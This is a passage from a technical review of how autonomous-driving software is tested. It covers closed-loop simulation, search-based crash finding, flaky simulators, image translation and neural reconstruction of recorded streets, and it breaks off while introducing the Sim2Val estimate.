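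Some newer tools instead check that the car changes speed. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn 110 traffic rules from Germany and California into test rules, each giving a type of road, a change to the scene, and how the car should respond. The changes include fog, rain, snow and night, and the responses include slowing down. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) also includes a rule that a car should slow down when day changes to night.

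These rules require the car to slow down but don't specify by how much. A car that slows from 100 to 99 km/h satisfies them, while a car already driving through a car park at 10 km/h may fail even though it has no need to slow further. The stopping-distance formula gives a stricter test, but the tester must first measure how far the system can see in that fog. The result also depends on the road surface, because wet asphalt lowers *a*.

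Tests of the detector alone have a related problem. When software adds fog to a clear image, the labels usually stay the same, as they did in Mohamed and Huang's data. Some of their images have a visibility of 50 metres, which makes β about 0.06. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, and beyond about 92 metres this fog reduces even the contrast between pure black and pure white to less than one level. A label at 120 metres therefore marks a car that the image no longer shows. If missing that car counts as a detector failure, engineers will look for a defect they cannot repair. The vehicle instead needs to drive slowly enough for the distance it can still see.

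## Searching for crashes in fully simulated driving

To find out whether a missed pedestrian leads to a crash, developers put the driving system in a virtual world and let it drive. Researchers usually use a simulator based on video-game technology. CARLA, an open-source simulator with ready-made towns, runs on the Unreal Engine. BeamNG specialises in soft-body physics, which computes how a car's parts bend instead of treating the car as one rigid block.

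### One drive, 20 steps a second

A test starts from a scenario, which specifies the road, the weather, the other road users and what they will do. The simulator builds this scene, places the tested car in it and runs the closed loop in small steps. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe steps of 0.05 seconds in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. In each step, the simulator renders the camera and lidar data, the driving system returns a command, and the physics engine computes how the car moves. The simulator also moves the other road users before the next step begins.

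The run ends when the car reaches its destination or time runs out, and in many set-ups also when it crashes. The oracle then checks the recorded drive for violations such as colliding, running a red light or leaving the lane.

A one-minute drive takes 1,200 of these 0.05-second steps, and each step needs new sensor data and a new command. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes on average. Longer steps save time but delay every reaction. A car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres in 0.05 seconds and 2.1 metres in 0.15 seconds.

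Simulated time can also hide processing delays. Testers often run CARLA in synchronous mode, where the virtual world stands still until the driving system returns its command. A network that needs 0.3 seconds per frame then drives as well as one that responds instantly. On a real car, that delay would use up two-thirds of the 0.45-second margin in the low-sun example.

Simpler simulators skip rendering and give the driving software the exact position of every object. If the driving system uses a neural network for perception, the test leaves that network out. These simulators also move the car with a bicycle model, which treats the front wheels as one wheel and the rear wheels as another.

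### Whether frame errors predict bad driving

A network can process a recorded frame in a fraction of a second, so slower closed-loop tests are worth running only if they reveal problems that open-loop tests miss. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) reports that Codevilla and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in CARLA in 2018. They found that a network's errors on fixed images did not correlate with how well it drove, and that two networks with similar errors could drive very differently.

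Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the steering networks Autumn and Chauffeur in 50 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator. According to Stocco and colleagues, a drive failed in closed loop if the car strayed about 1.5 metres from the lane centre, and in open loop if the steering angle differed from that of the simulator's autopilot by more than 2.5 degrees on average. The cars often left the lane even though the average error was small. Haq and colleagues concluded that open-loop testing is too optimistic because it misses the accumulation of errors. In 2021 they added a third network, and the most common outcome became a drive that failed in closed loop despite a small average steering error.

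Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. For a car with speed *v* and distance *B* between its axles, a small constant steering error ε, in radians, shifts the car sideways by about

*y* = *v*²ε*t*² / (2*B*)

after *t* seconds. At 50 km/h, with 2.7 metres between the axles, an error of only 0.2 degrees adds up to 12 centimetres after one second and 1.1 metres after three. Now suppose the error is 2 degrees to the left on one frame and 2 degrees to the right on the next. The car turns by half a degree and back again, and ends up about 6 millimetres off its line. An open-loop test would score this harmless wobble ten times worse than the constant error that takes the car out of its lane.

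In closed loop, the network may also correct its drift. If it steers back by 1 degree for every metre off centre and straightens out in time, a constant steering error of 0.2 degrees leaves the car only 20 centimetres off centre.

Stocco and colleagues doubted that accumulation explained the missed failures. The autopilot and the network take different paths through the same scenario, so the autopilot's steering angle may be wrong for the view in front of the network. Averaging over the whole drive also dilutes large errors that last only a few seconds. If the mean error is 0.02 for 17 seconds and 0.4 for the last three, when the car leaves the road, the average is 0.077, which is below the limit of 0.1 (2.5 degrees).

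They repeated the comparison with a Donkey Car, a radio-controlled model car, on an 11-metre track and in a simulated copy of it. To cause failures, they corrupted the camera images with noise, blur, fog and other effects as the car drove. They examined only the three seconds before the car left the road, and for each frame they treated the steering angle from the most similar labelled training image as the correct one.

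| Car and network | Failed drives with large frame errors | Normal driving with small frame errors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 94% |
| Simulated, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Physical, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 83% |
| Physical, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 86% |

When Stocco and colleagues used the original method on the simulated car, the frame errors missed many more of the 18 failures. Their table lists 11 misses for Autumn and 9 for Chauffeur, but the percentages in their text imply 18 and 8.

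The new agreement rates are impressive, but they don't show that an open-loop test could have predicted the failures, because the researchers could select the last three seconds before a failure only after the car had driven off the road. Their frames also came from the failed drive itself, whereas an ordinary open-loop test uses recordings of someone else's driving. The rates do show that large errors usually came just before a failure. Strong image corruption makes this likely, so an open-loop test may still miss a slow drift caused by tiny errors.

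On the physical car, some large errors were false alarms. In one bend, the human driver steered about 10 degrees and the network 16. In another case, the network began to turn a few frames before the human did. The car stayed on the road both times.

### Searching instead of waiting

Most random scenarios end without incident, so search-based testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem. A tester chooses the scenario's parameters, a range for each, an oracle, and a fitness function that measures how close a drive came to failure. Unlike neuron coverage, fitness depends on what the car did, so the search does not need access to the network's weights.

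Take a vehicle that cuts in front of the tested car on a motorway. In this invented example, *d* is the gap when the lane change begins, Δ*v* is how much slower the other vehicle is, and *L* is how long it takes to change lanes. Suppose the tested car keeps its speed until the other vehicle is fully in its lane. The gap has then shrunk to *d* − Δ*v* · *L*. Dividing by the speed difference gives the time to collision, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed:

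TTC = *d*/Δ*v* − *L*.

The search tries to make this number small, and the oracle reports a failure below 0.5 seconds. Four random scenarios start it off:

| Scenario | *d* (m) | Δ*v* (m/s) | *L* (s) | TTC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 24 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 40 | 8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 36 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Selection favours A and B, which came closest to failure. Crossover mixes their parameters. Combining the gap from B with the other two values from A gives a new scenario with a TTC of 24/10 − 2 = 0.4 seconds, which counts as a failure. Mutation changes one parameter slightly. If Δ*v* in scenario A rises from 10 to 11 metres per second, the TTC drops from 1.0 to about 0.7 seconds. The best old and new scenarios form the next generation, and the search repeats these steps until it runs out of time. A real driving system has no such formula, so every TTC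 in the table would require a simulated drive.

Once the search has found a failure, small changes to it produce many more. Widening the gap from 24 metres to 24.2, for example, gives a TTC of 0.42 seconds, which counts as a new failure but is practically the same event. A diversity rule discourages such near-duplicates. One common version keeps an archive of earlier scenarios, rescales each parameter to run from 0 to 1, and rewards scenarios that are far from everything in the archive.

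Suppose the ranges are 10 to 50 metres for *d*, 2 to 12 metres per second for Δ*v* and 1 to 4 seconds for *L*. The near-copy is 0.2/40 = 0.005 from the first failure. A scenario with *d* = 15, Δ*v* = 5 and *L* = 2.6 also has a TTC of 0.4 seconds, but its distance from the first failure is √(0.225² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.58. With a threshold of 0.2, this scenario would enter the archive and the near-copy would not.

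### A recent search and its failures

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, searched cut-in scenarios much like this one and scenarios in which a pedestrian crosses the road. They tested Autoware Mini, a modular driving system that the University of Tartu also runs on a real Lexus. Their tool divides the tests between CARLA and a simple simulator that does no rendering. Before each test, a classifier uses the scenario's parameters to estimate how likely the two simulators are to give the same verdict. If the estimate is above 0.8, the test runs in the simple simulator, and otherwise it runs in CARLA.

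Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with searches that used only one of the simulators, and with a surrogate search, which uses a statistical model to predict fitness and skips the simulation when the prediction's uncertainty is low. Each search ran six times, for 2.5 hours on the cut-in scenario and 3 hours on the pedestrian scenario. They counted only failures that also occurred in CARLA. To measure variety, they grouped similar failures into clusters and calculated the share of clusters that each search reached.

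| Search | Cut-in: failures per run | Cut-in: clusters reached | Pedestrian: failures per run | Pedestrian: clusters reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 0 | 0% | 17 | 23% |
| CARLA only | 129 | 83% | 76 | 60% |
| Surrogate | 88 | 17% | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 177 | 100% | 247 | 94% |

The surrogate search found more than twice as many pedestrian failures as CARLA alone but reached far fewer clusters, so a large count can consist mostly of repeats. Failures also include events without a crash. In the pedestrian scenario, the oracle records a failure whenever the moving car comes within a metre of the pedestrian.

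Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier for the gains. But on Autoware Mini, SimFusion's advantage over choosing between the two simulators at random was only 17%. If that figure holds for the pedestrian scenario, random choice found about 211 failures per run, almost three times as many as CARLA alone. Most of the gain there would then come from using both simulators rather than from the classifier.

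The classifier also needed 7.4 hours of paired runs before the search could begin. Spreading those hours over six searches raises the time per pedestrian failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still less than half of the 142 seconds with CARLA alone.

The simple simulator also let some failures through. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of its passed pedestrian tests in CARLA, 20% failed.

### Whether a crash is worth repairing

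Some of the crashes that a search finds are unavoidable, such as the one in which a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead. In the worked example, the gap was 4 metres when the first cut-in was complete, and the speed difference was 10 metres per second. A car that only then began braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would need 10²/14 ≈ 7.1 metres to remove that difference, so it would crash. A car that reacted half a second after the lane change began would need about 12 of the 24 metres available. Whether this crash is a defect depends on how early one expects the system to recognise a cut-in. In the more distant scenario, with the same TTC of 0.4 seconds, a car that braked at the last moment would avoid a collision by about 20 centimetres.

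Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, apply an explicit rule. They call a crash avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds, the tested car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

*v*²/(2 · 6.5) + 1.5 metres.

At 60 miles per hour, this comes to about 57 metres. The rule includes no reaction time, so it may label some unavoidable crashes as avoidable. It also treats the vehicle ahead as stationary, which can have the opposite effect.

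In tests by Ghazal and colleagues, one language model proposed the positions and speeds of two other cars around the car being tested, and a stronger model gave advice when the search stalled. Each of ten runs had a budget of 450 one-minute scenarios. About 91% of the scenarios ended in a crash, compared with 79% for PAFOT, a genetic search over the same positions. PAFOT found more crashes per simulated hour, 179 against 136, but its results varied widely. The researchers suspect that some of its runs placed a car right beside the tested car, which produced a burst of almost instant collisions.

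In the language-model search, 39.8% of crashes at 60 miles per hour were avoidable, compared with 80.3% at 48 miles per hour. Ranking tests by crashes alone would slightly favor the faster setting, although it exposed about half as many crashes that better driving might have prevented. The tested driver was CARLA's built-in autopilot, so the figures describe the search more than any neural network.

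An avoidable crash may still be too improbable to matter. For example, two cars that manoeuvre around a third for a minute in order to hit it are not behaving like ordinary traffic. Testers can narrow the range of each parameter, but a combination of normal values may still be unusual. They can also learn the behaviour of other vehicles from real traffic and make only the dangerous moments more frequent. Researchers have also tried this with virtual cars on a test track.

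Even when a crash is both avoidable and plausible, the fault may lie in the simulator.

### Different verdicts on the same test

A simulated test should give the same result each time, but often it doesn't. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) reran random tests in five set-ups based on CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the set-up and the requirement, between 1% and 74% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others. In one CARLA scenario, the car stopped behind a cyclist on one run and hit the cyclist on another, and both runs looked realistic. In a different scenario, the car drove normally once, but on a rerun left the road for no visible reason, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

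Osikowicz and colleagues tested TransFuser++, an end-to-end system that combines camera and lidar data, on 220 short CARLA routes with one dangerous event each. The verdict changed between runs on 43.6% of the routes, and collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were inconsistent. But the MetaDrive tests used a much smaller network in simpler traffic, so the simulator alone may not explain the difference.

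*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) traces the problem to game engines, which are seldom deterministic. Game developers run many calculations in parallel to speed up rendering, and the order in which they finish can vary. A tiny difference in position slightly changes the next camera image, which may change the next command.

Simple tasks are less affected. The lane-keeping set-up had the lowest rate in Amini and colleagues' study, and *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5% for simulated road tests.

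Inconsistent tests distort a search because the search keeps whatever scored worst. Suppose 1,000 harmless scenarios each have a 2% chance of a random crash. Running each one once will produce about 20 crashes, and hardly any will happen again. Single runs can also miss real failures. A scenario that fails on 30% of runs has a 70% chance of passing one test and a 17% chance of passing five in a row. When Amini and colleagues repeated each random test and kept its worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs, though repetition also gives every test more chances to fail.

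Rerunning tests to deal with inconsistent results is slow. At 13 minutes per run, running 100 scenarios ten times each would take nine days on one machine. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise inconsistent tests from a single run. In three set-ups, the classifiers scored between 82% and 96% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100% is perfect.

Some variation between runs may be realistic, since no two real approaches to a cyclist are identical. A failure rate over many runs can be more informative than the result of a single run. However, the random order of calculations in a game engine has no known relation to the variation in real traffic, so crashing in 30% of simulated runs does not mean a 30% risk on the road. Testers who want realistic variation can add it deliberately, for example by changing the other drivers' reaction times, and store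 the random seed so that they can repeat the run.

### Agreement as a filter

Rerunning a test cannot expose an error that the simulator makes every time, but running it in a second simulator might. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives the example of a 70-metre road with three bends. The same lane-keeping network stayed in its lane in Udacity's simulator but left it in BeamNG and the Donkey Car simulator.

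Overall agreement rates can make such conflicts look less serious than they are. In the SimFusion experiments, the simple and the detailed simulator agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner, but nearly all of this agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, and at most about a quarter of the failures in either simulator also occurred in the other.

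Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco built MultiSim, which runs every road in two simulators and searches for roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre in both, by similar distances. They tested three neural lane-keepers: the convolutional network Dave-2, a vision transformer, and TCP, which also takes planned waypoints as input. The search ran for 6 hours, or 3.5 hours for TCP. To check the failures, they reran a sample five times in a simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all five runs.

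On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. Digital siblings, an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the tests, reached 65%. The best choice of simulators depended on the network, which a developer could not have known without the third simulator. BeamNG and Donkey reached 99% for Dave-2 and 98% for the transformer. For TCP, they reached only 25%, while BeamNG and Udacity reached 80%.

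Part of the higher rate comes from the method itself, because a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two new simulators, while MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two and needed only one more. The number of valid failures is a fairer comparison, and for Dave-2 the best single simulator found about as many as the best pair. It also found its first valid failure sooner, after 23% of the time budget instead of 40%. For Dave-2, the filter mainly saved engineers from sorting through false alarms afterwards. For TCP, the better pairs also found more valid failures.

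A filter that keeps only the failures reported by both simulators works better when the simulators' errors are independent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenarios would cause a real failure, and each simulator reproduces 80% of these but raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 950. One simulator alone then reports 40 real failures and 95 false alarms, so 30% of its reports are right. If the simulators' errors are independent, both report the same 32 real failures and about 10 false alarms, and the share rises to 77%. If half of each simulator's false alarms come from a shared simplification, about 50 false alarms remain and the share is only 39%. In both cases, the filter increases the number of missed failures from 10 to 18.

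The simulators in these experiments probably share simplifications. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and rigid-body physics, and all three simulators showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather. The experiments also did not confirm the "valid" failures on a real car. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which introduced digital siblings, found that two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone, but the failures were those of a digital twin, which is itself a simulation.

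Requiring simulators to agree can also discard the most realistic result. If one simulator reproduces the glare of a low sun and the other doesn't, the car may hit a pedestrian in the first and stop in time in the second. The rule would then dismiss the crash as a simulator fault, even though the first simulator was more accurate. Disagreement is therefore a reason to find out which difference between the simulators changed the outcome, and to check that feature against real sensor data or a real car.

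## Photorealistic simulation from recordings and generative models

Game-engine simulators build their scenes from hand-made 3D models, and a network trained on real images may fail in them only because the asphalt looks unrealistic. Developers try to prevent such failures by making the simulated sensor data more realistic. Image translation makes the frames of an ordinary simulator look more like real camera images. Neural rendering builds a 3D model of a street from a recorded drive and renders it from new viewpoints. World models can also generate sensor data for unrecorded events.

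### Repainting simulator frames

An image-translation network turns one kind of picture, such as a CARLA frame, into another, such as a photograph of the same road. Most such networks have a generator trained against a discriminator, as DeepRoad's does. Pix2pix learns from matched pairs of pictures, and its training also penalises every pixel that differs from the matching real picture. Making pairs takes a lot of work, because someone has to copy real streets into the simulator or label real photographs pixel by pixel.

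CycleGAN learns from two unpaired collections. One generator, *G*, turns simulated frames into realistic ones, and another, *H*, turns real frames into simulated ones. As in DeepRoad, training also penalises any change that remains after translating a frame there and back. This penalty is the cycle loss

‖*H*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*‖₁ + ‖*G*(*H*(*y*)) − *y*‖₁,

where *x* is a simulated frame, *y* is a real one, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. If *G* paints over a parked car, *H* usually can't restore it on the way back, so the loss rises. But a pedestrian 20 metres away may fill only 45 by 15 pixels, less than 0.1% of a 1280 by 720 image, and losing such a small figure adds little to the total. The generator can also hide the information that *H* needs in pixel patterns too faint for a person to notice.

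Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, examined whether translation makes tests more accurate without hiding faults. They compared CycleGAN with neural style transfer, which copies the texture of one picture onto another, and with a translator of their own called SAEVAE. To build SAEVAE, they first trained a network *V* to compress and rebuild images of the target kind. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. They then froze *V* and trained a second network *F* to minimise

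‖*F*(*x*) − *x*‖₁ + α · ‖*V*(*F*(*x*)) − *F*(*x*)‖₁.

The first term preserves the content of the simulated frame, and the second pushes the result towards images that *V* can rebuild.

They tested four steering networks and the object detector YOLOv5 on fixed images:

| Test images | Mean steering error (lower is better) | Car detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.245 | 0.0143 |
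| Simulated, untreated | 0.522 | 0.0065 |
| Simulated, SAEVAE | 0.364 | 0.0079 |
| Simulated, CycleGAN | 0.469 | 0.0038 |
| Simulated, style transfer | 0.522 | 0.0054 |

SAEVAE closed 57% of the gap in steering error, and CycleGAN closed 19%. For detection, SAEVAE closed 18% of the gap, while the other two methods widened it. However, the detector hardly worked even on its own kind of image, where it scored 0.0143 on a scale from 0 to 1. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how translation would affect a good detector.

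The steering networks drove 100 random roads in closed loop in BeamNG. With SAEVAE, they left the lane 24% to 40% less often than with untreated images. But no real car drove these roads, so SAEVAE could have removed false alarms or hidden genuine faults. The steering networks' training images also came from a simulator, Udacity's Jungle track, so the translators were converting one simulator's images into another's.

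Amini and Nejati estimated how many faults each set of images could reveal by counting clusters of similar activations inside the network, assuming that failures in the same cluster share a cause. For the steering networks, the untranslated images formed 2 to 15 clusters and the SAEVAE images 50 to 104. They concluded that translation did not reduce the images' ability to reveal faults. But the count can rise whenever a network distinguishes more kinds of image, whether or not it fails on any of them. Checking whether each failure that also occurs on a real car still occurs after translation would provide stronger evidence.

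In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) ran YOLOv3 to detect vehicles in KITTI, a set of German street recordings, and in a simulated copy of the same streets. For lane keeping, they ran Dave-2 on images from a Donkey Car's indoor track and from its simulated twin. They saved pix2pix and CycleGAN at three stages of training, which gave them six image translators for each task.

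All six translators reduced the steering error. For vehicle detection, only the most fully trained CycleGAN produced errors that did not differ significantly from those on real images. Pix2pix did worse on this task even though it had trained for 23 hours, about nine times as long as CycleGAN. Lane keeping on an indoor track is probably easier because the network needs little more than the lines, whereas a detector needs the shape of every car. Developers therefore cannot assume that a translator will work for one network because it works for another.

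These comparisons used fixed images. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022) reports that, in closed-loop tests in CARLA, a lane-keeping system drove more like it did in reality when a translator converted the camera images. Translation speed matters more in closed-loop tests. Amini and Nejati needed 1.94 seconds of computing per simulated second without a translator, 2.11 with SAEVAE, 2.72 with CycleGAN and 19.37 with style transfer.

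Translating each frame separately can also create false movement, as may have happened in DeepRoad's tests of Autumn. *NeuralSRender* (2026) translates whole videos with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture step by step. It also uses the simulator's G-buffer, a record of the geometry and material at each pixel. Training such a model is difficult because only simulated videos come with an exact G-buffer, and they look artificial. For real videos, the geometry and material have to be estimated, and the estimates are noisy.

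### What image-quality scores predict

Developers often support a claim of realism with a score. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images of the same view pixel by pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and mean squared error MSE,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE).

A higher PSNR means a closer match between two images of the same view. At 20 decibels (dB), a typical pixel is off by 10% of the brightness range. LPIPS compares the images using features from an image-recognition network, and a lower score means a closer match.

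When no matching real image exists, researchers compare whole collections. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) summarises the features of the real and generated images by their means μ and covariances Σ, and computes

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(Σᵣ Σ₉)^(1/2)),

where *r* stands for real, 9 stands for generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares similar features without reducing them to means and covariances. Lower is better for both.

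None of these scores gives extra weight to the part of the image that determines the test result. Suppose a rendered frame has a PSNR of 28.3 dB. If the renderer omitted a pedestrian filling 45 by 15 pixels, and those pixels changed by 0.4 on average, the PSNR would drop by only about 0.3 dB. A slight change in the colour of the sky could lower it more.

Lambertenghi and Stocco compared 13 image-quality scores with the behaviour of the networks. On CycleGAN's lane-keeping images, higher PSNR went with smaller steering errors (correlations between −0.33 and −0.45). On pix2pix's vehicle images, it went with larger detection errors (0.30 to 0.35), so choosing frames by PSNR would have tended to favour the worse ones. FID correlated with steering error at 0.64 but with detection error at only 0.24, though these figures come from only a few image-translation models.

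Their most reliable score is based only on the object that matters for the task. A segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, marks the cars or the road before and after translation, and the score measures how much the two results differ. The score correlated positively with prediction error for every translator, with values from 0.15 to 0.57. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in prediction error.

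*Are NeRFs Ready for Autonomous Driving* (2024) is more favourable to standard scores. It compares perception networks on real and neurally rendered data and finds that FID and LPIPS are strong indicators of the gap between the two. The results may differ because the techniques produce different errors. Rendered copies of recorded frames are usually blurred or damaged in ways these scores detect, while an image translator can leave a car out of an otherwise sharp, convincing street, which the scores may not detect.

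### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Neural rendering starts from a recording instead of a hand-made world. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network learns the colour and density of every point in space, with colour depending on the viewing direction. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows its line of sight and adds up the colours it meets. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids. The renderer sorts those that overlap a pixel from near to far and blends them:

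*C* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ),

where *c*ᵢ is the colour of ellipsoid *i* at that pixel and αᵢ its opacity. Suppose a dark ellipsoid with brightness 0.2 and opacity 0.6 lies in front of a pale one with brightness 0.8 and opacity 0.5, and white sky (1.0) lies behind both. The dark one contributes 0.12 and the pale one 0.4 · 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.16. The remaining 20% comes from the sky, so the pixel's brightness is 0.48.

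Training begins with a rough set of ellipsoids, often from lidar points. The software renders each recorded viewpoint, compares the result with the recorded frame, and adjusts the ellipsoids to reduce the difference. After training, it can render views the camera never recorded.

Splatting is much faster than older methods. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured splatting at 55.4 frames per second in light traffic, compared with 8.5 for an earlier radiance field. In dense traffic, ordinary splatting slowed to 12.1 frames per second. Removing ellipsoids that contributed little and compressing the rest raised this to 38.5, while the PSNR of the vehicles fell only from 25.5 to 25.2 dB.

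To edit the traffic, the software needs to separate it from the street. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes separate layers for the background, the road surface, vehicles and pedestrians, with the sky stored as an image around the scene. To remove a car, a tester deletes it from the list of moving objects. To move it, the software applies a rotation *R* and a shift *t* to each of its ellipsoids, which changes the centre μ and the shape matrix Σ to

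μ′ = *R*μ + *t*  and  Σ′ = *R*Σ*R*ᵀ.

If a tester deletes the van from the low-sun example, the renderer has to show the pavement behind it, which the camera may never have recorded. Moving the van can expose its far side, which is also missing from the recording. Li Auto fills such gaps with a diffusion model, and NVIDIA has a tool that builds a complete vehicle from one or more pictures. Both tools can only estimate what the missing surfaces look like.

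Light causes another problem, because the recorded colours include the sunshine or shade of the original moment. A car recorded in full sun still looks sunlit after a tester moves it into the shadow of a building. Li and colleagues estimate the light around the car's new position from the nearby background, recolour the car to match and add a shadow beneath it. This approximation may be poor when the sun is low, because long shadows and glare then determine whether a camera can detect a pedestrian.

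### Leaving the recorded path

A reconstruction is most reliable close to where the recording car drove. Training only requires that the ellipsoids look right from the recorded viewpoints, and they can do so from the wrong distance. Suppose a road marking is 12 metres ahead, but training placed it 10 metres away on the same line of sight. From the original position, the rendered pixel is correct. If the camera moves 3 metres to the side and has a focal length of 500 pixels, the marking appears

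500 · 3 · (1/10 − 1/12) = 25 pixels

from where it should be. A car that drives straight along a street provides few sideways views that would reveal the mistake, especially for objects directly ahead.

Images rendered away from the recorded path can contain defects, which complicates safety tests. A car that swerves around a pedestrian leaves that path at the moment that determines whether it passes, and if it then steers badly, the cause may be a defect in the image. NVIDIA and Li Auto use lidar to keep the reconstructed road flat and evaluate the result from viewpoints 3 metres to the left of the original path. Li Auto creates extra training images by projecting recorded frames and lidar points into shifted viewpoints.

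Making simulated images look better can make a test less accurate. NVIDIA's diffusion model Harmonizer removes visible defects and adds shadows to inserted vehicles. The images look clearly better to people, but their image-quality scores usually fall and perception networks usually perform worse on them. NVIDIA suspects this happens because the cameras used to train Harmonizer differ from those in the simulated car, and it recommends retraining the model on at least 3,000 image pairs from the target cameras.

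*SymDrive* (2025) addresses the same weakness by using one diffusion model both to repair new views and to blend edited traffic into the scene. Such hybrids let the simulation depart further from the recording, but the repaired pixels are predictions, which the perception network cannot distinguish from recorded detail.

### Closed-loop tests in reconstructed streets

UniSim, a 2023 simulator from the self-driving company Waabi and its academic partners, turned a single recorded drive into an interactive scene with simulated camera and lidar data. Testers could change the car's path and add, remove or move other vehicles. In 2024, NeuroNCAP tested end-to-end driving systems in simulated crash scenarios modelled on Europe's consumer safety tests. Systems that performed well on ordinary recordings often failed to avoid a vehicle placed in their path. These failures exposed a weakness of open-loop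 tests, but no one repeated the scenarios with a physical car to check how many of the crashes would also happen in reality.

*DriveEnv-NeRF* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) aims to forecast how a driving system would perform in a particular real place. *HUGSIM* (2024) uses splatting for a larger benchmark, with more than 70 sequences from four public datasets and over 400 scenarios. After each command, it updates the tested car and the surrounding traffic and renders the next view.

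NVIDIA's open-source AlpaSim comes with more than 900 reconstructed scenarios and lets researchers swap the driving system, the renderer or the traffic model. Testers can also configure artificial delays so that a slow network does not benefit from the simulation pausing while it computes. Reconstruction has also become faster. NVIDIA's standard pipeline takes about 18 minutes per scene on one graphics card, while *Instant NuRec* (2026) predicts the ellipsoids in a single pass and reconstructs a 10- to 20-second scene in roughly 1.5 seconds. Its PSNR on Waymo's recordings is 28.26 dB.

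The most direct test of validity is to run the same driving system in the reconstruction and on the street. Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (*Cam2Sim*, 2026) did this with a Dave-2 network that steered a Volkswagen Passat along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich, while another controller kept the speed at 20 km/h. They rebuilt the street in CARLA and ran the network there, first with CARLA's own images and then with images from Gaussian splatting, with three drives in each setting.

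| Measure | Real street | Splatting images | CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR against the recording | – | 16.7 dB | 11.2 dB |
| LPIPS against the recording | – | 0.488 | 0.757 |
| FID against the recording | – | 37.7 | 245.9 |
| Failed drives | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 100% | 20% to 23% |
| Positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | – |
| Average steering jitter (rad/s) | 1.167 | 0.867 | – |

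With CARLA's images, the car left the road twice and hit another car once. These were false alarms, and none occurred with splatting images. But with splatting, the car spent two-thirds of its drive outside the corridor that the real car had kept to, by an average of 49 centimetres, which can be enough to scrape a parked vehicle on a narrow street. It also steered more smoothly than the real car, so a test for jittery steering could have given false confidence.

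The real car never failed, so the experiment could not show whether the reconstruction reproduces real failures. Three successful drives are also weak evidence of reliability. The scene contained parked cars but no moving traffic, so the network never had to react to another road user.

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) checks fidelity with three end-to-end systems. Their open-loop path-prediction errors were very close, but a gap remained between open-loop and closed-loop performance. Planning more often or over a shorter distance did not necessarily remove this gap, so close agreement on individual frames is only a first step.

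### Using simulation to sharpen a real average

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used paired drives to improve estimates of average performance. They had 138 real drives through intersections, a simulated copy of each and 781 additional simulated drives. If *F* is the real measurement and *G* the simulated one, the estimate is

μ̂ = mean(*F*) − β · [mean(*G* for the paired drives) − mean(*G* for the additional drives)].

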